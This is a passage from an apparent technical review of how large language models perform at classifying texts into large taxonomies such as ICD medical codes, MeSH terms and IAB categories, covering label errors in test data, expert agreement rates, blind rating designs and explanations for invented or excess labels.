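For DNB-AI, a little over a third of the unmatched suggestions were correct, about a third were incorrect, and the rest were technically correct but irrelevant. These shares are approximate because the catalogue comparison used the full test set, while the librarians saw only a sample. The fixed length of the list also forces some suggestions to be unmatched. If a book has three catalogue terms, at least two of any five suggestions must be unmatched.

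The ranking also changed, with Annif falling from first against the catalogue to fourth with the librarians and DNB-AI rising from fourth to first. D'Souza, Sadruddin and colleagues (2026), in *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset*, later had librarians check the output of three systems on 50 records. Many of the highly ranked terms were related to the book but didn't describe it exactly, and the language-model system often chose plausible terms that were too broad.

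### Errors in the test data

Expert labels can also be wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) looked for labeling errors in four standard datasets of yes-or-no questions about whether one text was factually consistent with another. Four language models answered 160 questions from each dataset. Where their combined answer differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers judged the question again without seeing either answer.

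Researchers in one study found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. After they corrected these labels, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.83. The F1 of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on the uncorrected labels, fell from 0.76 to 0.73.

This correction probably favoured the language models. The researchers rechecked only questions where the models and the dataset disagreed, so every label they changed moved towards the models' combined answer. Even so, their error rates imply that the original label was right in slightly more than half of the disagreements.

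Later work has found both that annotators omit many labels and that models make real errors. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) describes a test set of 25,200 images, each with one label for the activity it showed. When annotators added every other label that applied, the average rose to 4.74 per image. A model that predicted exactly the expanded set of labels would have had an inflation ratio of 4.74 and a pooled precision of 0.21 when scored against the original labels.

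In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model's extra labels were mostly mistakes. The model judged whether medical texts gave a patient certain sensitive diagnoses, and a person who couldn't see its answers checked 300 of the texts. The model had found every diagnosis the person found, but 19 of its 51 positive answers (37%) were wrong. In 15 of those 19, it had inferred the diagnosis from symptoms alone.

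Hospital records can omit codes that apply and include codes that don't. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) had professional coders recode 302 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public collection of American intensive-care records that researchers often use to test coding systems. The original records had 5,250 codes. The new coders assigned 3,414, of which 2,370 matched. Although they could consult the original codes, scoring them against those codes as if they were a model gives a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.45 and an F1 of 0.55.

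Part of that gap has causes other than error. More than a third of the stays had no surgical notes, so the new coders couldn't confirm many of the procedures, and coding rules had changed since the original work. But the new coders also added about 3.5 codes per stay that the hospital hadn't recorded. An older analysis of the same collection, *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020), estimated that hospital coders had left out some common codes up to 35% of the time. That estimate came from software that searched the discharge diagnoses, so it includes the software's errors.

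Indexers of medical literature make mistakes too. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* (Smalheiser, Menke and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of articles filed under *Malus*, the genus of the apple tree. In 8% of them, "apple" meant something else, such as a brand.

### How often experts agree

If two experts with the same text and rules choose different labels, a model can't match both. Researchers often measure agreement between indexers with Hooper's measure, which is the set accuracy of one person's labels against another's. For one text, an agreement of *J* corresponds to an F1 of 2*J* / (1 + *J*), which puts human agreement on the same scale as a model's F1 score.

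*12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) collected studies of the US National Library of Medicine's indexers, who assign MeSH terms. The largest, by Funk and Reid (1983), covered 760 articles. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams' medical coding of the same 110 patient visits.

| Experts and task | Agreement | Equivalent F1 |
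|---|---|---|
| MeSH indexers, main headings | 48% | 0.65 |
| MeSH indexers, all terms | 55% | 0.71 |
| MeSH indexers, standard tags such as "Male" | 75% | 0.86 |
| Medical coding teams | 73% | 0.84 |
| Medical coding teams, after removal of indefensible codes | 77% | 0.87 |

Where the agreement figures are averages over texts, the true average F1 can be slightly lower than the table shows. Kamen and Kamen report an F1 of 0.92 for their vote on advertising categories, which is higher than any of these scores, though experts may agree more easily on advertising categories.

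Shing and colleagues' audit helps separate mistakes from differences in judgment. Independent clinicians removed the codes they considered indefensible, and agreement rose by only four points, so most of the remaining disagreement was between codes the auditors considered defensible.

Some of these differences disappear when coders discuss them. In the *MDACE* project, two hospital coders first worked separately on three patient charts, marking each code and the words that supported it. Their agreement was 65%. Two coders of doctors' bills, who had to mark every piece of evidence, reached 38%. Some coders had included optional details, such as symptoms and the external cause of an injury, that others left out. After they reviewed the differences and a supervisor decided any that remained, agreement was almost complete.

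Agreement is also higher on simpler tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision*, tested coders from 58 Chinese hospitals on 25 short cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79. The task was easier still in *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners' free-text diagnoses*, which used only 105 codes. Two raters had a kappa of at least 0.81 for 69 of those codes.

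### A relevant label can still break the rules

An extra label can be relevant even if the experts were right to leave it out. A label is relevant if it describes something in the text, and it conforms if the taxonomy's rules would have an expert assign it. Cataloguing rules often ask for a short list, so many relevant labels don't conform.

Smalheiser and colleagues explain why MeSH indexers leave out so many applicable terms. Indexers generally assign only the 8 to 20 most important topics, so that a search won't return articles that mention a topic in passing. If a broad term and a narrower one both apply, they assign only the narrower one, because the search engine automatically includes narrower terms. A search for "central nervous system", for example, also finds articles filed under "brain" or "spinal cord". A model that adds "central nervous system" to an article about the brain is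 therefore correct, but the extra label doesn't help anyone find the article.

The right length for a list also depends on its purpose. Smalheiser and colleagues want shorter lists for topics, in line with the indexing policy of leaving out minor ones. They want complete lists for study designs because researchers who review all the evidence on a treatment need to find every trial, and a missing "Randomized Controlled Trial" label could remove a relevant one from their review.

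Medical coding rules can also exclude a code that is true of the patient, as with the unnecessary code for difficulty walking. Yuan and colleagues consider such extra codes less harmful than missing ones, because it is easier to delete an unnecessary code than to notice a missing one. Experience at the National Library of Medicine suggests that deleting extra labels isn't always easy. According to *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, the library's software once gave indexers long lists of suggestions with a precision of about 30%. Indexers couldn't tell whether an unexpected term was a bad suggestion or something they had overlooked, so they went back to the article and took longer to finish.

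### Rating the labels blind

To separate the two standards, researchers could mix the model's labels with the experts', remove duplicates and hide where each label came from. Raters who hadn't worked on the texts would then judge whether each label describes the text and whether the rules require it. They would need the same text and rules as the original experts. At least two people should rate each label so researchers can measure how often raters disagree.

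The table gives an invented example with 100 articles. The experts assigned 400 labels and the model assigned 600, of which 300 matched.

| Source of the label | Number | Relevant and allowed | Relevant but against the rules | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and experts | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Model only | 300 | 90 | 120 | 90 |
| Experts only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Against the original labels, the model's precision is 0.50 and its inflation ratio is 1.5. According to the ratings, 85% of its labels are relevant and 65% are also allowed. The experts missed 90 labels, so the corrected list has 490 and the inflation ratio falls to 1.22. A library could reduce the 120 relevant labels that break the rules by stating the rules in the prompt or enforcing them with software. Avoiding the 90 irrelevant labels would require better judgment from the model.

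Raters should also judge the labels that the model and experts agree on, because both can make the same mistake. Adding some deliberately wrong labels would show how lenient the raters are. If they accept one in ten of these, they are probably accepting some of the model's errors too.

The model's explanations should also be hidden from the person checking its labels. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), one of the researchers checked 60 passages for each label that a model had assigned. The researcher was supposed to rely only on the passage and the label's definition but also read the model's reasons, which the study acknowledges may have influenced the verdicts. The model commonly made the mistake of assigning a label to a passage that discussed a criterion without using it to judge anything, and a persuasive explanation could make that mistake easy to miss.

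Blind rating can't find a category that neither the model nor the experts proposed. Recall calculated from the mixed list is therefore likely to be too high. Adding labels from a second model or a new expert would reduce the problem.

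## Why skill at generating text does not guarantee correct classification

Language models can write a clear summary of almost any article, yet when they classify articles into a large taxonomy, they invent categories, assign too many and miss correct ones. One explanation has four premises. Taxonomies follow conventions that the texts don't state. General training teaches a model only some of a taxonomy's conventions and codes. Training to predict plausible text doesn't reward a model for staying inside a list or giving the right number of labels. Larger models don't remove the problem. The evidence is strongest for the premise about unstated conventions and weakest for the one about larger models.

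### Conventions that the text does not state

A medical coder has to decide which of the problems in a doctor's note to record. Shing and colleagues describe two coders who read the same note about a constipated patient and chose no codes in common. One chose "other constipation" and a code for not having had a Covid-19 vaccination. The other chose "unspecified constipation" and quadriplegia. A professional auditor considered all four codes defensible.

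Conventions may also vary with how insurers pay. Private Medicare plans receive payments that depend on recorded diagnoses. Shing and colleagues cite Geruso and Layton's finding that patients in these plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would under traditional Medicare.

To test how much such conventions matter, Shing and colleagues described the coding style of each dataset with ten scores from 1 to 5. One score covers how many of the patient's problems to code, from the main complaint alone to everything in the record. Another covers how freely to infer a diagnosis from drugs and test results. A language model estimated the scores from up to 150 coded records per dataset, and a program turned the average scores into written instructions. The researchers added these instructions to a prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, without training the model further. The table shows the average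 F1 for diagnosis codes, in percent.

| Instructions about conventions | Summarised conversations | Outpatient notes from several hospitals | Public notes, first team's codes | Public notes, second team's codes | Hospital stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Estimated for the dataset | 59.1 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Every score at 1 (code very little) | 35.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 10.7 |
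| Every score at 5 (code very freely) | 31.0 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 38.4 |
| Estimated from each record's own expert codes | 62.8 | 58.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 47.9 |

Telling the model the conventions raised F1 by 15 to 26 points on the four outpatient datasets. On the notes from several hospitals, where the gain was 26 points, telling the model only to code very little raised F1 by 22, so most of the gain there probably came from shorter lists of codes. The same instruction helped much less on the public notes and lowered F1 on the conversations, where the model needed more specific guidance.

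Some of the benefit may come from better instructions of any kind. When Shing and colleagues started from an optimized prompt, adding the conventions raised F1 by only 3 to 5 points on three of the outpatient datasets, but by 18 points on the notes from several hospitals.

The conventions also explain some of the differences between coding methods. When Shing and colleagues ran four methods with the same model, average F1 ranged from 39.0 to 49.5. After they added the conventions, the range narrowed to 52.1–56.2. A method that appears to be better at coding notes may just have a prompt that happens to suit the test data.

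Hospital stays were the exception, since stating their conventions slightly lowered F1. Shing and colleagues suspect that the ten scores suit outpatient visits, which averaged 2.3 codes, better than hospital stays, which averaged 14.5. The hospital's coders had also used the full patient record, while the model saw only the discharge summary, so stating the conventions could not supply diagnoses that the summary left out.

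Average F1 never rose above 71, even with scores estimated from a record's own expert codes. The two teams that coded the public notes disagreed on about a quarter of their codes but had almost identical scores, so the ten scores can't capture every convention. The method also needs coded records to estimate the scores, so it isn't strictly zero-shot. A hospital that knows its own rules could write them into the prompt instead.

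### Knowing the disease but not the code

A model can identify a disease but give the wrong code for it. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues (2025) gave five chatbots sections of 300 hospital discharge summaries, leaving out the main diagnosis. OpenAI's o3 named the right diagnosis for 90% of the patients but gave a correct ICD-9 code for only 45%. For Gemini 1.5, the figures were 79% and 15%.

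The true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. A program accepted a diagnosis if its meaning was close enough to the hospital's wording, so a related but different disease could pass, whereas the codes had to match exactly.

The German tumour study, *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, found a similar pattern. Before extra training, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified whether a short German text described a tumour diagnosis 97% of the time. Its ICD-10 codes had the right first three characters for 74% of the diagnoses and were completely right for 24%. The model had learned much more about tumours and the broad layout of the taxonomy than about individual codes.

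### What training on official descriptions adds

Hou and colleagues tested whether supplying the missing codes would be enough. They first trained models on all 74,260 ICD-10 codes and their official descriptions. In a second stage, they added examples with variations found in clinical writing, such as typing errors and abbreviations. The table shows how often their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave exactly the right code.

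| Test | Before training | After official descriptions | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official descriptions | under 1% | 98.8% | – |
| Same descriptions with the words reordered | 0.01% | 36.2% | 87.5% |
| Typing errors | 0.01% | 58.4% | 94.2% |
| Medical abbreviations | 0.01% | 93.8% | 96.6% |
| One diagnosis inside a sentence | 0% | 49.5% | 97.3% |
| Several related conditions | 0% | 3.9% | 98.0% |
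| Real clinical notes | 0% | 0% | 69.2% (first code only) |

The study's headline result, a rise from under 1% to 97%, combines the Llama models' starting point with the final score of GPT-4o mini, which started at 3.35%. More importantly, Hou and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same official descriptions, so these scores measure memorization. Llama 3.2 1B still failed on every real note after memorizing nearly the whole list.

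Some failures happened because the models could not recognise a diagnosis in different words. Larger models were better at this. After the same first stage of training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right code for 78% of the reordered descriptions, compared with 36% for the 1B model. The second stage raised the 1B model's score to 88%, so training could also teach it to use what it had memorised.

The 69.2% for real notes covers only the first code in each answer. Of the first four codes, 64.3% were right. If the notes had as many codes as the hospital stays in Shing and colleagues' study, four codes would be at most 28% of the codes the model should have found, so the result is little evidence of how many it missed. The result may also come from fewer notes than the 10,000 Hou and colleagues describe, because their totals include only 2,211 first codes.

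They also examined 535 incorrect codes from 200 notes. Better memory for codes would fix few of these errors. In 42% of cases, nothing in the note supported the code, such as a tobacco dependence code for a note that never mentioned smoking. In another 38%, the note described symptoms but lacked the measurements needed for the diagnosis. The model broke a coding rule in 12% and misread the context in 8%, for example by coding a past cancer as a current one.

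Hou and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack specialised knowledge and have no inherent weakness at the task. Their results support the first claim more clearly than the second, because the models did lack the codes, but supplying them wasn't enough for correct classification.

### Valid codes and correct codes

The German study trained eight models on more than 500,000 questions and answers it had created from public coding catalogues, then tested the models on 2,024 short diagnoses from a hospital's tumour records. Training raised exact accuracy on ICD-10 from 1–24% to 41–58%. Showing the untrained models five examples in the prompt changed accuracy by no more than about four points, so the gain didn't come only from learning what an answer should look like.

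The text contained enough information to determine the recorded code for only about 70% of the diagnoses, so the best model's 58% is closer to the practical limit than it looks. Models still made mistakes when the text was complete.

Training cut the highest rate of invalid answers from any model from 38% to 0.08% for ICD-10, and from 43% to 7.3% for ICD-O, a separate classification for tumours. These rates aren't hallucination ratios, because an answer counted as invalid when software couldn't find a code in it. This could happen when the model wrote a long explanation that the software cut short. A nonexistent code in the right format could also have counted as valid.

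The models clearly invented some of the invalid ICD-O answers. ICD-O has one set of codes for a tumour's location and another for its cell type, and the models sometimes joined parts of both.

Removing invalid answers didn't always lead to correct ones. Training reduced Qwen3-32B's invalid ICD-O answers from 22.2% to 0.4%. With invalid answers counted as wrong, the share with the right three-character location rose only from about 56% to 58%. The share with the exact location rose from 16% to 26%.

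The models also did better on the catalogue with more descriptions per code. The ICD-10 training data had about 17 descriptions per tumour code, while the ICD-O data had about 3 per location. After training, Llama 3.3 70B got 58% of the ICD-10 codes and 40% of the ICD-O locations exactly right. The study suggests that the lack of synonyms in the ICD-O data contributed to this gap, which would fit Hou and colleagues' results for reworded descriptions.

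### Extra codes after training

Training on whole notes can teach a model more of the task than training on a catalogue. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) used artificial clinical notes to avoid exposing patients' data. Training on these notes raised Llama 3 70B's F1 from 0.18 to 0.70 for diagnosis codes and from 0.19 to 0.74 for procedure codes.

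The test notes came from the same process as the training notes, so the model may have partly learned patterns specific to that process. Clinical experts then reviewed the labels on 100 notes. Against the labels they accepted, the model had a recall of 0.86 but a precision of only 0.32, which implies that it assigned roughly 2.7 codes for each one the experts accepted.

Some of the extra codes may have been correct. The experts could only accept or reject labels proposed by the labelling process, so a correct extra code counted as an error if the process had missed it. Still, this result and the unsupported codes in Hou and colleagues' study suggest that a model can learn the taxonomy without learning when to leave a code out.

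### What next-token training rewards

When the training text is a note followed by its correct codes, next-token training tries to minimise

loss = −[log P(first token of the codes | note) + log P(second token | note, first token) + …]

This loss differs from the scores researchers use for classification. If the model writes M25.562 instead of M25.561, training penalises it mainly for the last character, but the whole code is wrong under F1. Training also penalises the model if it assigns a higher probability to the same codes in a different order from the training text, although order does not affect F1.

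Wang and colleagues tried to correct this mismatch by adding a second stage of training. For each note, the model writes several lists of codes, and a program calculates the F1 of each. It then compares each list with the others:

advantage = (F1 of this list − average F1 of the group) / standard deviation of F1 in the group

Training makes lists with a positive advantage more likely and lists with a negative advantage less likely. This rewards the whole list instead of each token.

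Ordinary next-token training on coded notes produced most of the improvement. The F1 reward improved results further, especially when the models could choose from the full set of codes. The training text therefore seems to matter more than learning one token at a time. General text contains few complete notes with their official codes.

Rewarding a model based on F1 wouldn't always make it assign the number of labels a user wants, because the list with the highest expected F1 can include categories that are more likely wrong than right.

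Before Wang and colleagues trained them, the models in their study mostly gave too few correct codes. Qwen3-4B found 1.6% of the expert codes on the full ICD-9 list, and 24.2% of its valid codes were right. So next-token training doesn't always lead to long lists, and Kamen's inflated answers need another explanation, such as the wording of the prompt.

### Different names for the same category

Good writing can use many names for the same thing, but a taxonomy usually accepts only one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, showed how this can lead to wrong answers. In their example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and "whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option listed. A language model may assign a higher probability to "bathtub", which is not listed. This takes probability away from "whirlpool bath", so a poor option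 such as "puddle" can score higher.

The same thing could happen with the surfing article. Suppose a model gives "Beach Holidays" a probability of 35%, "Seaside Vacations" 25%, "Adventure Travel" 20% and "Beach Travel" 15%. Only the last two are in the taxonomy. The three names for beach travel add up to 75%, but a program that picks the most likely existing category would choose "Adventure Travel". If the model could write freely, it would probably invent "Beach Holidays".

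Holtzman and colleagues reduce this effect by considering how likely each name is without the text:

score = P(category name | text) / P(category name | a neutral prompt for the same task)

If the neutral prompt gives Adventure Travel 10% and Beach Travel 3%, their scores are 2 and 5, so Beach Travel wins. On one set of science questions, this method raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%, but on a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

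These experiments used models from 2019 and 2020 and scored the options without listing them in the prompt. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, found that listing them removes most of the problem. They also worked out when competing names can't change the answer:

probability of everything outside the list < probability of the top option − probability of the second option

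For example, suppose the top two options have probabilities of 55% and 35%, and the other options on the list have none. Only 10% is left for answers outside the list. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, its total would be 45%, still below the first. When the prompt included the options and two worked examples, competing names could have changed at most 5% of the answers from models trained to follow instructions.

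Competition between names is therefore a good explanation for labels that models invent from memory, and it is consistent with models inventing fewer labels when the prompt contains the list. It doesn't explain most category inflation, because the extra labels are usually real categories. It also doesn't explain all the errors models make when the prompt lists the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options made some older models less accurate, even though those models put more probability on the listed answers.

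### Writing an answer and choosing one

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models can produce good answers without understanding them as well as a person would. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task had two versions, one that required writing an answer and one that required choosing the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse than them at choosing.

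When GPT-4 had to choose the best summary of a news article, its accuracy fell from 100% when the wrong summaries were about something else to 19% when they were wrong in subtle ways. People remained accurate in both versions. Large taxonomies also contain many subtle distinctions, such as the one between bookkeepers and accounting clerks.

The comparison partly reflects how the researchers scored the tasks. Human judges could accept many written answers, but only one option counted as correct in the choice task. Classification is similarly strict. "Fantasy" sensibly describes the story about demons and prophecy, but it is wrong under the IAB taxonomy, which requires Fiction. A model could understand the story fully and still make this mistake.

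The tested models are also three years old, and most of the tasks had short lists of options. The study supports the general point that writing well doesn't prove a model can choose the right option, but it doesn't show that poor understanding causes most errors with taxonomies. The model o3 did much better on diagnoses than on their codes, which suggests that not knowing the codes matters too.

### Why a model may guess

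Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from almost the opposite view of writing and choosing. They argue that generating a valid answer is harder than judging whether an answer is valid, because a writer has to avoid every invalid one. They prove a lower limit for the error rate of a model trained only to reproduce the patterns in a body of text:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (number of valid strings / number of invalid strings) − calibration error

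The misjudgment rate comes from a yes-or-no test of whether strings are valid. Half the strings are valid examples from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the probability the model assigns to each string determines whether it is accepted as valid. The calibration error is small if those probabilities are accurate on average.

This formula's results for codes agree with the evidence on gaps in a taxonomy's numbering. ICD-10-CM uses so few of the possible codes that the ratio of valid to invalid strings is about 0.003. If a well-calibrated model misjudged 10% of the test strings, at least about 20% of the codes it wrote would be invented. In ICPC-2, most combinations are real codes and the ratio is more than 3, so the formula gives no useful lower limit on the share of invented codes.

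Kalai and colleagues' result doesn't contradict *The Generative AI Paradox*. Their formula compares two abilities of the same model and uses random errors, while that paper compares models with people and includes carefully chosen wrong options. It may be easy for a model to reject a random code but hard to choose between two neighbouring ones.

They also discuss facts that have no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Rare codes may cause similar trouble, but codes aren't completely arbitrary, because their first characters follow the taxonomy's structure. This may be why the German study found many more correct three-character groups than complete codes. Official code lists also appear on many websites, so even a rare disease's code may occur more than once in the training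 text.

Later training could discourage guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, guessing can raise the score but can't lower it. Medical coding tests create the same incentive when an empty list scores zero. But once a list contains some correct labels, adding a wrong one lowers F1, so F1 doesn't reward unlimited guessing.

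This incentive could contribute to invented codes and to models' tendency not to answer that no category fits. Kalai and colleagues didn't test classification with large taxonomies, and their lower limit applies to models before they learn to follow instructions. The limit also matters little when the prompt contains the full list of categories, because the model can check a name against the list without having memorized it.

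### Compression as a hypothesis

Kamen offers another explanation for the modest scores on the IAB taxonomy. The main difficulty, Kamen argues, is compressing many kinds of text into only 690 categories, which can't reflect everything people write about. DMOZ, a former web directory that Kamen uses for comparison, had more than 750,000 entries. Kamen argues that next-token training doesn't guarantee the ability to compress texts this way.

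Kamen didn't test this hypothesis, because the study used one taxonomy and no extra training. A direct test would have experts and models classify the same texts using several taxonomies of different sizes. If having too few categories were the main problem, models should agree more with the experts when the taxonomy is larger.

Most existing results count against the hypothesis. Langezaal and colleagues' system was less accurate with narrow occupational categories than with broad ones, and Lin and colleagues found lower accuracy with longer lists of options. These aren't perfect tests, because narrow categories can require details that the text lacks.

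"Compression" might instead mean deciding which topics are important enough to label. Models have trouble with that, but how much depends heavily on the instructions. Shing and colleagues' prompts changed F1 by as much as 26 points without changing the number of available codes.

### Larger models and newer models

Kamen also argues that larger models alone don't ensure better classification. In that study, most models had similar F1 scores despite large differences in size. The German tumour study found a clearer benefit from size. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the exact ICD-10 code for 5.9% of the diagnoses and Llama 3.3 70B for 23.8%. After training, the gap was smaller, with the 8B model at 45.1% and the 70B model at 57.5%.

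When models come from different generations, size matters less than these comparisons suggest. *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on assigning codes for patients' social circumstances from hospital notes. The results below show how often each model's answer matched exactly.

| Model | Exact match |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.5% |
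| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.4% |

The three best models write out their reasoning before they answer. Two of them are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B. The study suggests that reasoning helps with long prompts and with complicated rules about what to include or exclude. But the task covered social circumstances, a small part of ICD-9, so the models didn't have to search a large taxonomy.

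Reasoning helps less when the model has to remember a code, because it can narrow down the disease but can't reliably recover a code the model never learned. In Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues' test, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 45% and 40% on codes, compared with 41% for ChatGPT-4. In the German study, three Qwen3 models ran with reasoning on and off. With it on, they took more than 100 times as long and were no more likely to give the exact ICD-10 code, though they more often chose the right three-character group.

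Results from 2026 on the full medical taxonomy are better than those of the early tests but far from perfect. *LearnActCoder* (2026) reports an F1 of about 47% on 500 hospital records coded in ICD-9 and 41% on 500 coded in ICD-10, using GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.8, with Shing and colleagues' basic prompt, scored 48.8% on hospital stays, almost the same as CAML (48.9%) and PLM-ICD (50.1%), two classifiers trained on such records.

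The comparison changes on the four outpatient datasets, where PLM-ICD's F1 was between 11% and 30%. Claude's was between 29% and 48% before its prompt included the local conventions, and between 55% and 70% afterwards. A large model can therefore adapt to new conventions through its prompt, while a trained classifier keeps applying the conventions of the data it was trained on.

Better models do improve classification, but the evidence suggests that they still need information about the taxonomy and how it is used locally. Part of the remaining gap also comes from codes that experts disagree about and diagnoses missing from the notes, which a larger model can't correct by itself.

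### When the taxonomy is the problem

Another explanation is that the problem lies in the taxonomy instead of the model. Categories may overlap, have vague names or sit in odd places. *Hierarchical Text Classification with LLM-Refined Taxonomies* (Golde, Jedema and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Design" appearing under both "Web" and "Fashion". A model given only the name "Design" can't determine which of the two categories it refers to.

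Golde and colleagues asked three Claude models to rewrite whole taxonomies. The models could rename, move or merge categories, or add levels between them. A program compared each rewritten path with the original and discarded changes to paths that didn't exist. The researchers then trained a small text classifier, DistilBERT, on the original and rewritten versions. The table shows the classifier's mean F1 per label.

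| How the classifier saw the categories | Amazon reviews | Book descriptions | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| As unnamed outputs | 0.142 | 0.348 | 0.720 |
| As numbers showing their place in the taxonomy | 0.351 | 0.508 | 0.767 |
| By their original names | 0.457 | 0.583 | 0.785 |
| By rewritten names, best result | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.802 |

Rewriting the categories raised F1 by 1.7 to 2.9 points. The largest gain was on the book descriptions, where the best version came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which renamed 108 categories and merged none. That gain therefore didn't come from merging similar categories, which could have made the task easier.

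Giving categories meaningful names helped more than improving those names. On the Amazon reviews, replacing position numbers with the original names raised F1 by 10.6 points, while rewriting those names added 1.8. This suggests that when a taxonomy consists of codes, a model could choose a written description and software could attach the corresponding code.

The results may not carry over to zero-shot classification, because DistilBERT learned the categories from thousands of labelled texts and doesn't generate its answers as text. One sign of a difference is that Golde and colleagues got slightly better results using only the last name in each path, while full paths worked much better in Yoshimura and Kashima's zero-shot test on Amazon reviews.

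Rewriting a taxonomy is also limited in practice because insurers still expect official ICD codes and advertisers still buy space by IAB category. An operator can show the model clearer names and convert its answers back, as long as each new name corresponds to one official category. If the rewritten taxonomy merges two categories, the operator can't determine from the model's answer which official one to return.
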